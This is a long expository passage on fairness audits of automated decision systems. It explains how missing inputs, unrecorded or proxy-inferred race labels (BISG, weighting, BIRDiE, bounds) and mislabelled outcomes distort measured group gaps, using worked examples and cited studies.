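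Weighting works as it does for selective labels, with the chance of a complete record in place of the chance of a known outcome. In the example, 720 / 0.9 and 120 / 0.6 restore the original 800 and 200. An auditor without the predictions has to estimate these chances from other recorded facts. Vazquez and colleagues propose combining several candidate models of the chances, and prove that the result is right in large samples if at least one candidate is correct at each site. A few candidates work better than many similar ones. They also show that treating estimated weights as known gives wrong intervals. An auditor using the bootstrap can avoid this by re-estimating the weights in every resample.

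| Method | What it assumes | How it can shift a gap | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping incomplete records | Completeness is unrelated to the prediction, within each group and, for error rates, each outcome | Raises the rates of a group whose refused members have more blanks | Complete and incomplete records differ on recorded facts |
| One typical value | The typical value leads to the same decisions as the real ones | Moves a whole group's blanks to one side of a cutoff | Nearly everyone with a filled-in value gets the same decision |
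| Multiple imputation | Recorded facts explain the blanks, and the model of the missing values is right | Pulls groups together if the model omits the group label | Implausible values, or gaps that vary widely between copies |
| Weighting | Recorded facts explain the blanks, and every kind of person has some complete records | Lets a few people dominate a group's rate | Very large weights, or weighted totals that don't match the full file |

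An auditor can look for evidence that values are not missing completely at random, but the data can't show whether they are missing not at random, meaning that the blanks depend on the missing values themselves. She can instead test how much such a pattern would matter. For example, she can lower all the imputed incomes by 10%, then 20% and so on, and report how large a shift would change her conclusion.

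### How large the errors are

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete records in three public datasets. They measured gaps in recorded outcomes, such as the share of people with a high income, not gaps in a system's predictions. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| Data | Comparison | All records | Complete | Incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | White people and others | 10.1 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
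| Adult | Men and women | 19.5 | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| COMPAS | White people and others | 8.6 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| COMPAS | Women and men | 11.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Titanic passengers | First class and others | 31.5 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Titanic passengers | Women and men | 53.7 | 54.6 | 47.3 |

The gap was smaller among incomplete records in all six comparisons, and they concluded that such records are "fairer". Bhatti and colleagues object that the incomplete records may contain more people, from both groups, who rarely get the favorable outcome. If rates of 30% and 10% both halve, the gap halves too, but one group still gets the favorable outcome three times as often as the other. The smaller gap in COMPAS could also be due to chance, because the dataset has only 314 incomplete records. The standard error of a gap among them is at least 5.6 points, so neither COMPAS comparison shows a reliable difference.

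Comparing all records with only the complete ones is more useful to an auditor. Dropping the incomplete records moved the gap by less than one percentage point every time. This is partly because only 7% of the Adult records and 4% of the COMPAS records were incomplete, and dropping records can't change a group's rate by more than the share of its records that were dropped. If 2% of each group's records have blanks, for example, dropping them can shift the selection-rate gap by at most 4 points, and usually by far less.

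Zhang and Long (2021) tested weighting in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*. They deleted values from part of the COMPAS data and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the remaining complete records. They used the same records to estimate the gap in the model's accuracy between men and women, then compared this estimate with the gap in data they had left intact. The table shows the estimate's average error in percentage points over 100 repetitions.

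| Model used for the weights | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| True chances of completeness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Random forest | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

When values were missing at random, logistic regression removed most of the extra error, but it had the advantage of being the correct model. When values were missing not at random, it barely helped. Weights from the support vector machine gave a far worse answer than no weights. Zhang and Long suggest that flexible models do poorly because they learn which records happen to be complete. They therefore predict chances of completeness near 0 or 1, but the weights require the true chances. Some of the error that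 remains with the true weights may come from testing the forest on its training records.

They also prove a two-part upper limit on the error. The first part shrinks as the smaller group gains complete records. The second depends on how much the weighted records differ from the population, and more data doesn't reduce it. The limit is too loose to replace a confidence interval. In a simulation with 50,000 people per group, it guaranteed only that the gap was below 25 points, when the true gap was about 13.

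These results support using simple weights that the auditor can inspect and reporting the weighted figure next to the unweighted one. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of its own system, includes a similar comparison. The company adjusted its error-rate gaps for other demographic variables, first keeping "Unknown" as a category and then dropping everyone with an unknown value. The two versions agreed for sex, age and socioeconomic status. For race, the second version was less conclusive because it covered fewer people and so had wider intervals.

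### Why training studies don't settle the choice

Several larger studies compare ways of handling missing values, but they retrain the system each time. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets. They first checked whether disadvantaged groups have worse data, and found that missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. In an earlier version of the study, 17 columns had unequal rates of missing values, and the disadvantaged group had the higher rate in 14 of them. Extreme values and suspected label errors showed no consistent pattern, but they are much harder to detect than missing values, and an automatic check can miss them more often in one group than in another.

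They then compared models trained on filled-in data with models trained after dropping incomplete rows. Filling in missing values significantly worsened the gap in true-positive rates in 37% of 108 configurations and improved it in 15%. It improved the gap in positive predictive value in 31% and worsened it in 22%. When they compared only people privileged on two characteristics with people disadvantaged on both, filling in improved the gap more often than it worsened it on both measures.

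The choice of method affected the gap about half the time, in no consistent direction. But the test data also had missing values, which the researchers filled in using the same method as in training, or, for models trained only on complete rows, using averages for numbers and a placeholder for categories. Their results therefore reflect changes in both the model and the test data used to measure the gap.

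They also replaced extreme values with averages, which worsened the true-positive gap in 49% of configurations and improved it in 4%. An auditor should leave an extreme value alone if the deployed system also receives it, even if it is an obvious typing error.

Bhatti and colleagues kept their test data complete so that missing values would affect training but not measurement. They set missingness at 50% in the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, covered all three kinds of missingness, and trained four types of model. Dropping incomplete rows most often gave the smallest fairness gaps, while filling in the most common value or a value from similar people most often gave the largest. The kind of missingness usually made no significant difference.

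This does not support dropping incomplete records in an audit. An auditor wants the method that brings the measured gap closest to the true one, while a developer may want whichever method yields the smallest gap. The kind of missingness can also determine whether the gap measured in audit data is right. It could matter little in these experiments because the test data had no missing values.

### Missing facts recorded as zero

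Some missing values are recorded as zeros. American government agencies often have medical claims for people with public insurance but not for people with private insurance. A privately insured parent who received mental health treatment then has zero treatments on file, the same as a parent who had none. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, call this differential feature under-reporting. Counting blanks won't find these zeros, so an auditor should compare each group's share of zeros with an outside source, such as a health survey.

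Akpinar and colleagues studied the effect of missing inputs using birth records from a US county. They trained a model to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. They then set the parents' behavioral health data to zero for families without Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. When the model flagged up to 10% of all families as high-risk, it flagged Medicaid families about 10% more often than before. The true effect may be larger, since the original file probably already lacked some of the privately insured families' data.

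If the deployed system reads these zeros, the auditor should leave them in place, because the resulting gap in selection rates is a real difference in how the system treats families. But the zeros make the gap harder to explain. If she compares only families with no recorded treatment, the privately insured group will include many who did receive treatment, so the groups aren't comparable.

The usual remedies for missing values failed in their experiments with census and COMPAS data, where they set some of one group's values to zero:

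- Training only on rows without a zero gave the right model, but the model still received false zeros when it made predictions, and the disparity grew.
- Removing the whole column created a different disparity. Women in the census data worked 35 hours a week on average and men 40, so a model without working hours selected too many women as high earners.
- Multiple imputation replaced genuine zeros with positive numbers. In COMPAS, this turned a selection rate that was too low for the affected group into one that was too high.

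One proposed correction replaces every zero with the average true value among people whose records show zero. Suppose a group has 0.6 recorded treatments per person, 70% of its members show zero, and a quarter of its members' treatment histories are missing, regardless of how many treatments they contain. The true average is then 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 treatments per person. The missing 0.2 belongs to the 70% who show zero, so each zero becomes 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29.

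Combined with a corrected training method, this considerably reduced the disparity in COMPAS without a visible loss of accuracy. But the researchers had generated the outcomes from a linear model, which suits their method. The method also requires the share of histories that are missing. An auditor would have to take that share from another source, such as private insurance claims, or estimate it by assuming that the losses are random within each group. The method also gives every zero in a group the same replacement value, so with a cutoff it has the same weakness as filling in an average income.

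## Group membership that is unrecorded or guessed

An auditor who has the stored predictions doesn't need applicants' incomes, but she can't compare groups without group labels. Many applicants decline to give their race, and some organizations never ask for it. If a few labels are missing, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the gap between groups. If all of them are missing, she has to guess them from names, addresses and similar data, and wrong guesses can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is.

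### When some people have no label

Suppose a file of 10,000 applicants contains these counts:

| Recorded group | People | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7,000 | 3,500 | 50% |
| B | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| None | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |

Dropping the 1,000 people whose group is unrecorded gives a gap of 10 points. As with missing inputs, this does not distort the gap if selected and rejected people within each group are equally likely to have their group recorded. An employer that records race only at the interview does not meet this condition, because most of the people it rejects are never interviewed.

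Giving the unlabeled people their own category keeps them visible, but the gap between A and B is still 10 points. The category's selection rate of 45% is a weak check on whether these people are unusual. If they were a random sample of all applicants, the system would have selected about 47.8% of them, and chance could explain the difference. The difference could also arise if people in group B leave the question blank more often. For example, if the unlabeled people were half A and half B, and the system selected 50% of the A half and 40% of the B half, their overall rate would also be 45%.

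The auditor can instead compute bounds. The gap is smallest if all 450 selected people belong to B and all 550 refused people belong to A:

smallest gap = 3,500 / 7,550 − 1,250 / 2,450 = 46.36% − 51.02% = −4.7 points

It is largest if the selected people belong to A and the refused people to B:

largest gap = 3,950 / 7,450 − 800 / 2,550 = 53.02% − 31.37% = +21.6 points

With a tenth of the labels missing, the data alone don't show which group the system favors. Bounds are much more useful when fewer labels are missing. With 100 unlabeled people, 45 of them selected, the range is 8.3 to 11.4 points. At the same selection rate, the sign of the gap is certain as long as fewer than about 640 people are unlabeled. (Sampling error comes on top of all these ranges.)

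Knowing the size of each group does little to narrow the range. If another source showed that exactly 500 of the 1,000 unlabeled people belong to B, the gap could still be anywhere from −3.3 to +20.7 points, because the auditor wouldn't know which 500. If she also assumes that the selection rate for unlabeled people in each group is within 10 points of the rate for labeled people in that group, the range narrows to between 7.3 and 12.7 points. She can test that assumption by contacting a random sample of the unlabeled people and asking which group they belong to.

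New York's hiring-tool rule leaves people of unknown race or sex out of the impact ratios and requires the audit to state how many there were. A reader of such an audit would learn that 1,000 people had no label, but not that the tool selected 450 of them. Auditors should publish the number selected too, because without it the range of possible gaps widens to between −10 and +23.3 points. Sometimes the unlabeled people can't change the conclusion. In DCWP's worked example, the impact ratio for women was 0.979. If another 250 applicants had no recorded sex, the lowest possible ratio for women would still be about 0.81, just above the 80 percent threshold.

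The rule also lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include the reason for the exclusion and the category's size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd test of whether a group is too small, because 2% of 500 applicants is only 10 people, while 2% of 100,000 is 2,000, enough to measure a selection rate to within about 2 points.

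Sometimes most of the group labels are missing. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* took patients' race from their clinical documents and found it for only 920 of 7,166 cases. The company left the other 87% out of the comparison by race. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gap, and the company rightly called the result inconclusive. Bounds would be far too wide to help here because so many cases are unlabeled.

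### Combining two incomplete datasets

A lender that records no group labels at all may still know its applicants' occupations, and census tables show how ethnicity varies by occupation. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, use this kind of overlap to bound a gap. Their example is a bank whose system looks only at savings and occupation. The approval rate for an ethnic group is

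P(approved | ethnicity) = Σ P(approved | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | ethnicity)

where the sum covers every combination of savings and occupation. The bank's own system supplies the first factor. The second requires savings, occupation and ethnicity for the same people, but the bank has only savings and occupation, and the census has only occupation and ethnicity.

Many populations are compatible with both sources. If each of the three variables has two values, there are eight combinations, and the two sources supply six independent equations for their shares, which leaves two free numbers. The method tries 100 values of each, giving up to 10,000 possible populations, and computes the gap in every one. The smallest and largest gaps are the bounds.

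A made-up case shows how wide the range of possible gaps can be. Suppose a lender approves everyone with high savings and nobody else. It has 1,000 applicants who are manual workers, 300 of them with high savings, and 1,000 who are office workers, 600 of them with high savings. According to the census, group B makes up 40% of manual workers and 20% of office workers, so about 600 of the applicants belong to B. Anywhere from none to 500 of those 600 could have high savings, so the gap in approval rates could be anything from 64 percentage points against group B to 55 points in its favor. If savings were unrelated to ethnicity within each occupation, the gap would be 7 points against group B, but neither the lender's data nor the census can confirm that.

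In 25,000 simulated audits, Ramineni and colleagues found that the bounds always contained the true gap in selection rates, but were 57 points apart on average. They also used the average of all the possible gaps as an estimate. Its errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a better guide to how far off a single audit might be than the average error, which was almost zero. The researchers take that low average as a sign of accuracy, but they drew the populations at random, so true gaps in either direction should have been about equally common, and an estimate of zero every time would also have been right on average.

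The method can still give a definite answer in some cases. In the Adult census data, every possible disparate impact ratio between women and men was below 0.8, so the audited model would have breached the 80 percent rule however the variables were related in the missing data. But this test, too, used only three yes/no variables, and computation grows exponentially as variables are added. The census population also has to resemble the lender's applicants, who may have unusual savings for their occupation.

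### Guessing race from surname and address

Names and addresses are more informative than occupation, at least in the United States, where neighborhoods are segregated and many surnames are much more common in one racial group than in others. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set it out, the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r is

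P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all races r′. The first factor, from census surname tables, is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r. The second is the share of everyone of race r who live in that area.

Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. One in 50,000 white Americans and one in 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.6 / 50,000 = 0.000012 for white and 0.4 / 10,000 = 0.00004 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.00004 / 0.000052, or 77%. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by the fraction of each group with the applicant's first name.

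The formula assumes that surname and address are independent once race is known. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption. Broad racial categories break it too. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census tables must also match the people in the audit. If a lender's customers are much whiter than the country, the national racial shares will give probabilities that are wrong on average, so the auditor should use the customers' own racial shares instead if she knows them.

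Despite these problems, McCartan and colleagues report that BISG probabilities are generally well calibrated. BISG relies on tables of surnames by race, which many countries lack. *ℓBISG* (2026) presents a version that needs only lists of names typical of each group. This version performed as well as ordinary BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

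### How wrong guesses mix the groups

Even good probabilities can produce a poor estimate of a gap. The simplest way to use them is hard assignment, which gives each person the most probable label, but some of those labels will be wrong.

Suppose group A has 8,000 people and a true selection rate of 50%, and group B has 2,000 people and a rate of 30%. The proxy puts 400 people from each group into the other. If the misplaced people have the usual selection rates for their true groups, the measured rates are

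A: (7,600 × 50% + 400 × 30%) / 8,000 = 49%

B: (1,600 × 30% + 400 × 50%) / 2,000 = 34%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, although 92% of the labels are correct. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − m_A − m_B)

where m_A is the share of people labeled A who really belong to B, and m_B is the share of people labeled B who really belong to A. Here these shares are 5% and 20%. The smaller group's rate moves more, because the same 400 people make up a larger part of it. An auditor therefore needs to know how many of the people labeled B are really in B, which the overall accuracy of the proxy doesn't reveal.

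Xin and colleagues derived the same effect for regressions with several racial groups. The measured figure for each group is a weighted average of the true figures for everyone who carries its label. They then tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race when they registered. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for that person's ZIP code, age and sex. All the premiums assumed the same car, credit and clean driving record. The table shows how much higher each group's premiums were than those of white voters, in dollars a month.

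| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Proxy race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

The middle column shows the differences between the proxy's groups when every voter is assigned the average premium for their reported race, which isolates the effect of mixing. About 22% of the voters whom the proxy labeled Black had reported being white, and about 11% of those it labeled white had reported being Black. This mixing cut the difference for Black voters by more than a third.

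With the actual premiums, however, the proxy made the difference look larger than it was. An auditor who knew only about mixing would have expected the proxy to make it look smaller, and would have corrected the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Why errors tied to neighborhood can reverse the shrinkage

The mixing formula is accurate only if misplaced people are typical of their true group. With a proxy that uses addresses, they aren't, because its errors depend on where people live. It tends to label a white person in a mostly Black neighborhood as Black, and a Black person in a mostly white neighborhood as white. If premiums are higher in mostly Black neighborhoods, the white people wrongly added to the "Black" group have high premiums and the Black people wrongly left out have low ones, so both errors raise the group's average premium.

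Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use an example of two neighborhoods to show how much guessing group membership can distort a measured gap. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood, where 70 people belong to A and 30 to B. It refuses everyone in the poor one, where 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. Assigning group by neighborhood labels all the rich people A and all the poor people B, so the measured gap is 100 points. The mixing formula, which assumes that labeling errors are unrelated to approval, would have predicted 16 points.

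The North Carolina data fit this explanation. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number implied by the statewide share, the proxy's count of Black voters rose by about 22 relative to the true count. (The paper defines the difference as the true count minus the proxy's count, but its published averages match the totals only with the opposite sign.) After the researchers controlled for each ZIP code's racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining errors were still correlated with premiums.

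Adding control variables didn't correct the proxy's overestimate either. When the researchers compared voters of similar age and sex in ZIP codes with similar income, poverty and unemployment, the difference for Black voters fell to $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with the proxy. The proxy's figure was about 30% too high, as it had been without controls. This was probably a hard test, since the premiums differed between voters only by ZIP code, age and sex. Errors tied to neighborhood may matter less where individual facts such as driving record also affect the price.

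### Labels, weights or bounds

Instead of giving each person one label, an auditor can count them partly in each group. Someone with a 77% probability of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one. The selection rate for group r is then

Σ P(r | s, g) × selected / Σ P(r | s, g)

where both sums run over everyone in the file, and "selected" is 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in this weighted rate, in a large sample, is

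− average of Cov(belongs to r, selected) within each combination of surname and address / share of people in r

The weighted rate is correct if people with the same surname and address have the same chance of selection regardless of race, because the covariance is then zero. If the lender favors group A among otherwise similar neighbors, weighting attributes part of that advantage to group B and understates the gap.

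The table extends the two-neighborhood example. Its last column contains the bounds an auditor can compute from each neighborhood's racial makeup and approval rate without assuming anything about who got the approvals.

| What decides approval | True gap | Hard assignment | Weighting | Bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighborhood only (100% or 0%) | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 to 40 |
| Neighborhood, and A is 10 points ahead within each (80% and 70%, or 30% and 20%) | 30 | 54 | 21.6 | −6 to 86 |
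| Neighborhood, and B is 10 points ahead within each (70% and 80%, or 20% and 30%) | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | −14 to 94 |

The hard-assignment estimate is far too high in every row. The weighted estimate is exact in the first row, too low in the second and too high in the third.

Real mortgage data resemble the second row. Chen and colleagues used census tract alone to estimate racial gaps in approval among about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012, then compared the estimates with the gaps calculated from applicants' recorded race. Hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Many auditors assign a label only when its probability exceeds a threshold and drop everyone else. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants dropped from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse.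 The researchers warn that this doesn't support using a low threshold, because the error was smaller there only because two opposing errors happened to offset each other.

If an automated system's decision depends only on its inputs, two people with the same inputs get the same decision regardless of race. An auditor who includes all those inputs in the proxy can therefore safely use weighting to estimate selection rates. But accurate probabilities of race given surname, address, income, credit history and every other input are hard to find, since census tables don't cover most of these. Error rates are even harder to estimate, because if people in group B repay less often, they make up a smaller share of repayers than of applicants, and weights based on all applicants will count too many repayers as B.

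Another way to use the probabilities is to regress the outcome on them. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, examines what goes wrong when an analyst first simplifies them into labels. In a simulation with 8,000 records and four groups, a 95% confidence interval contained the true difference 95% of the time when the regression used the full probabilities. When it used the most probable label instead, the interval was 39% narrower but contained the true difference only 1% of the time. Even rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.2 lowered coverage to 91%. These figures are for the least precisely measured comparison, but they show that a narrow interval is not evidence that a proxy has worked.

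Kurbucz also estimated differences in voter turnout for 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using only surnames as the proxy and comparing people within the same precinct. The table gives each group's turnout relative to white voters, in standard deviations.

| Group | Reported race | Regression on probabilities | Hard assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
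| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The probabilities gave much better estimates than the labels for Hispanic and Asian voters. For Black voters, they did worse and missed most of a small difference. Kurbucz attributes this to national surname tables that don't quite fit one county.

A third experiment, with the Adult data, produced poor estimates. Its proxy predicted race from facts such as occupation and investment income, which also help to determine the outcome, a high income. For the least precisely measured comparison, the regression estimate was −0.58, but the true figure was −0.08. A machine-learning model that predicts race accurately from many inputs can therefore be a worse proxy than a surname.

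Bounds avoid these assumptions but give a range instead of a single estimate, as the last column of the neighborhood table shows. The range shrinks to a single number when neighborhood fully determines approval, but otherwise it can easily include zero. According to Xin and colleagues, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) showed that common fairness measures generally cannot be narrowed to a single value when race is known only through a proxy, and they derived the narrowest possible bounds. Elzayn and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to study racial differences in how often Americans face tax audits. These bounds still assume that the proxy's probabilities are correct, so they don't account for errors in the census tables.

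### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE that gives a single estimate without assuming that race is unrelated to the outcome among neighbors. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. For example, a white borrower named Smith would have to be as likely to get a loan as a white neighbor named Thomas.

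A small example shows why this helps. In one neighborhood, 80% of the people with one surname belong to group B, as do 20% of those with another, equally common surname. The lender approves 34% of the people with the first surname and 46% of those with the second. If a and b are the approval rates of groups A and B, then

0.2a + 0.8b = 34%

0.8a + 0.2b = 46%

The solution is a = 50% and b = 30%, a gap of 20 points. Weighting gives 43.6% and 36.4%, a gap of 7.2 points, because it applies the same approval rate to everyone who shares a surname, regardless of group.

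The calculation works only within a neighborhood. If the auditor used neighborhoods instead of surnames, she would wrongly assume that the neighborhood has no effect of its own. In the second row of the table above, this would give an impossible gap of 135 points.

With thousands of surnames and few people in many neighborhoods, the equations can't be solved so simply. BIRDiE starts with BISG probabilities and a provisional outcome rate for each race. It adjusts each person's probabilities using that person's outcome, re-estimates the rates from the adjusted probabilities, and repeats both steps until the rates stop changing. The analyst can pool information across neighborhoods to prevent erratic estimates for places with few people.

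The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The usual weighting method gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. The test favors BIRDiE because party registration differs greatly by race even among people with the same surname in the same area. Where such differences are small, weighting produces less error for BIRDiE to correct.

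BIRDiE's assumption fails if decision-makers react to names. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who reads job applications with the names on them but doesn't see the applicants. This manager can discriminate only through what is on the page, so weighting is appropriate if the proxy uses everything on that page. BIRDiE's assumption is more plausible if the names are hidden. The assumption can also fail when a surname indicates something that race doesn't, such as which Asian country a family came from.

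| Method | What must be true, besides accurate race probabilities | When it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard assignment | The errors in the labels happen to cancel out | Errors are common or tied to place |
| Weighting | Race makes no further difference among people with the same proxy facts | Decisions favor one group among similar neighbors |
| BIRDiE | Surname makes no further difference among people of the same race and place | People react to names, or a racial category is very broad |
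| Bounds | Nothing more | The range is too wide to decide anything |

The auditor can't use agreement between weighting and this kind of surname correction as a check. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a given place, weighting and the simplest version of their correction almost always give different answers. She has to decide which method's assumption is more credible based on how the system works. For a lending system that uses incomes but not names or race, BIRDiE is usually the better choice, because incomes often differ by race within a neighborhood. She should report the bounds next to the estimate.

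### Should regulators rely on proxies?

Regulators use proxies mainly because the law gives them little alternative. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, but its rules generally bar them from asking for an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. Without a proxy, nobody could check a car lender's record for racial differences. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted BISG for this purpose and used it in a 2013 case in which Ally Bank had to pay $98 million, including $80 million to borrowers. Similar cases against other car lenders followed.

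Insurance regulators have since taken a similar approach. Xin and colleagues describe a draft rule that Colorado published in 2023, under which life insurers would guess applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether it predicts approvals or premiums. A statistically significant difference above a set size would trigger further tests to find which data caused it. In 2024, New York State's financial regulator encouraged insurers to test for disparities and allowed them to infer race by accepted statistical methods, but didn't expect them to collect data on race.

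Critics mainly object that a guess about race is too weak a basis for large penalties. In 2015, Republican staff of a congressional committee called the Bureau's method "junk science". A study for a finance industry association had found in 2014 that BISG overstated racial differences in mortgage data, and independent research later found the same. But Xin and colleagues also cite studies in which proxies understated the differences, so the errors don't consistently favor either side in a dispute, and a company that passes a proxy test may still have a large racial gap.

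Whether a proxy for race is good enough depends on how the result will be used. It is good enough to decide which lenders to examine more closely, but I would want much more evidence before penalizing one. At a minimum, the conclusion should hold after weighting, a surname-based correction and reasonable changes to the race probabilities.

 

Self-reported race is better evidence than a proxy, and an auditor doesn't need it for everyone. Xin and colleagues mention a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold demographic data and run the comparison without showing the labels to the company. Where the law permits it, an auditor could also survey a random sample of customers. BISG can make the survey cheaper. If group B is only 5% of customers, the auditor can send more questionnaires to people whose names and addresses suggest that they belong to it, then weight the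 answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Errors in the proxy then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If only a few people don't reply, the auditor can use the bounds for unlabeled people to show how much their answers could have changed the result.

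## How wrong outcome labels move the measured gap

Even with good group labels, an auditor can't trust error rates or calibration if the outcome labels are wrong, and they often are. Adebayo and colleagues cite one review that found errors in 30% of 1,000 randomly chosen samples from a Google dataset of emotions in text. Another found errors in up to 37% of the annotations in MS COCO, a collection of labeled images.

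### From true rates to measured rates

An outcome label can be wrong in two ways. Let u be the share of people with the outcome who are recorded as not having it, and v the share of people without the outcome who are recorded as having it. For the lender in the running example, u is the share of repayers recorded as defaulters, and v is the share of defaulters recorded as repayers. Let b be the group's true base rate, t its true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate.

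Assume for now that the errors are independent of the prediction, so that a clerk is as likely to mislabel an approved repayer as a refused one, and likewise for defaulters. The recorded repayers then consist of a share b(1 − u) of the group who really repaid and a share (1 − b)v who didn't. The system approves t of the real repayers and f of the others, which gives

measured true-positive rate = [ b(1 − u)t + (1 − b)v f ] / [ b(1 − u) + (1 − b)v ]

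The same reasoning for the recorded defaulters gives

measured false-positive rate = [ b u t + (1 − b)(1 − v)f ] / [ b u + (1 − b)(1 − v) ]

Both formulas become simpler if q is the share of recorded repayers who really defaulted, and r the share of recorded defaulters who really repaid:

measured true-positive rate = t − q(t − f)

measured false-positive rate = f + r(t − f)

If the system does better than chance, t is larger than f. These errors therefore lower the measured true-positive rate or raise the measured false-positive rate, and the system looks less accurate than it is. The size of the shift depends on q and r, which can differ between groups even when u and v don't.

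The positive predictive value follows a different rule, because it starts from the people the system approved:

measured predictive value = true predictive value × (1 − u) + (1 − true predictive value) × v

### Errors in one group only

Suppose a clerk records 20% of group B's repayers as defaulters, regardless of the system's prediction. Of the 1,000 people in group B who repaid, 200 get the wrong label, 160 of them approved and 40 refused. Group B's true-positive rate stays at 80% (640 / 800), because everyone still recorded as a repayer did repay. But its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30% (360 / 1,200). Group A's labels are correct, so the auditor finds a 10-point gap in false-positive rates that comes entirely from the labels. Group B's positive predictive value also falls, from 80% to 64%.

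If the clerk instead records 20% of group B's defaulters as repayers, the false-positive rate stays at 20% and the true-positive rate falls to 840 / 1,200, or 70%. The system then seems to turn away too many people in group B who will repay, whereas in the first case it seems to lend too freely to people in the group who won't. An auditor who knows only that some of group B's labels are wrong can't tell which false impression to expect.

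Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, came across a gap of this sort while auditing speech recognition in India. They recorded 112 high school and college students from urban and rural areas, all of whom spoke English as a second language, and ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The outcome label here is a human transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate:

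word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

Experienced freelance transcribers produced the first version of the transcripts. The research team then corrected places where the transcribers had changed the grammar or shortened sentences. In a third version, the team added unfinished words and fillers such as "umm". The average error rate of all three systems fell by about 10% between the first version and the third.

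The systems appeared to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones with the first version, but the difference disappeared with the last. Rural students had made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who were urban, had corrected them against their instructions. Suppose a student says "he go to market yesterday" and the system transcribes it exactly. If the human transcript reads "he went to the market yesterday", the system is marked as making two errors in six words, a word error rate of 33%.

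The recordings and the systems' output stayed the same, so the transcripts alone must have changed the gap. That makes the result convincing despite the small sample. The study is weaker evidence that the systems treat rural and urban speakers equally, because it included only 112 students and Mishra and Gorana don't state how many were rural.

In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) measured how much professional transcripts can vary, using four human transcripts of the same 10 hours of African American English. The word error rate between one human transcript and another was 10% to 20%. The measured error rate of a speech recognition system could rise or fall by 5% depending on which transcript the researchers used as the reference.

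They had no recordings of other speakers, so they couldn't measure a gap between groups. But their result helps in judging the American audit that Mishra and Gorana had set out to imitate, which found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Even if the choice of transcript changed one group's rate by five percentage points and didn't affect the other's, most of the 16-point gap would remain.

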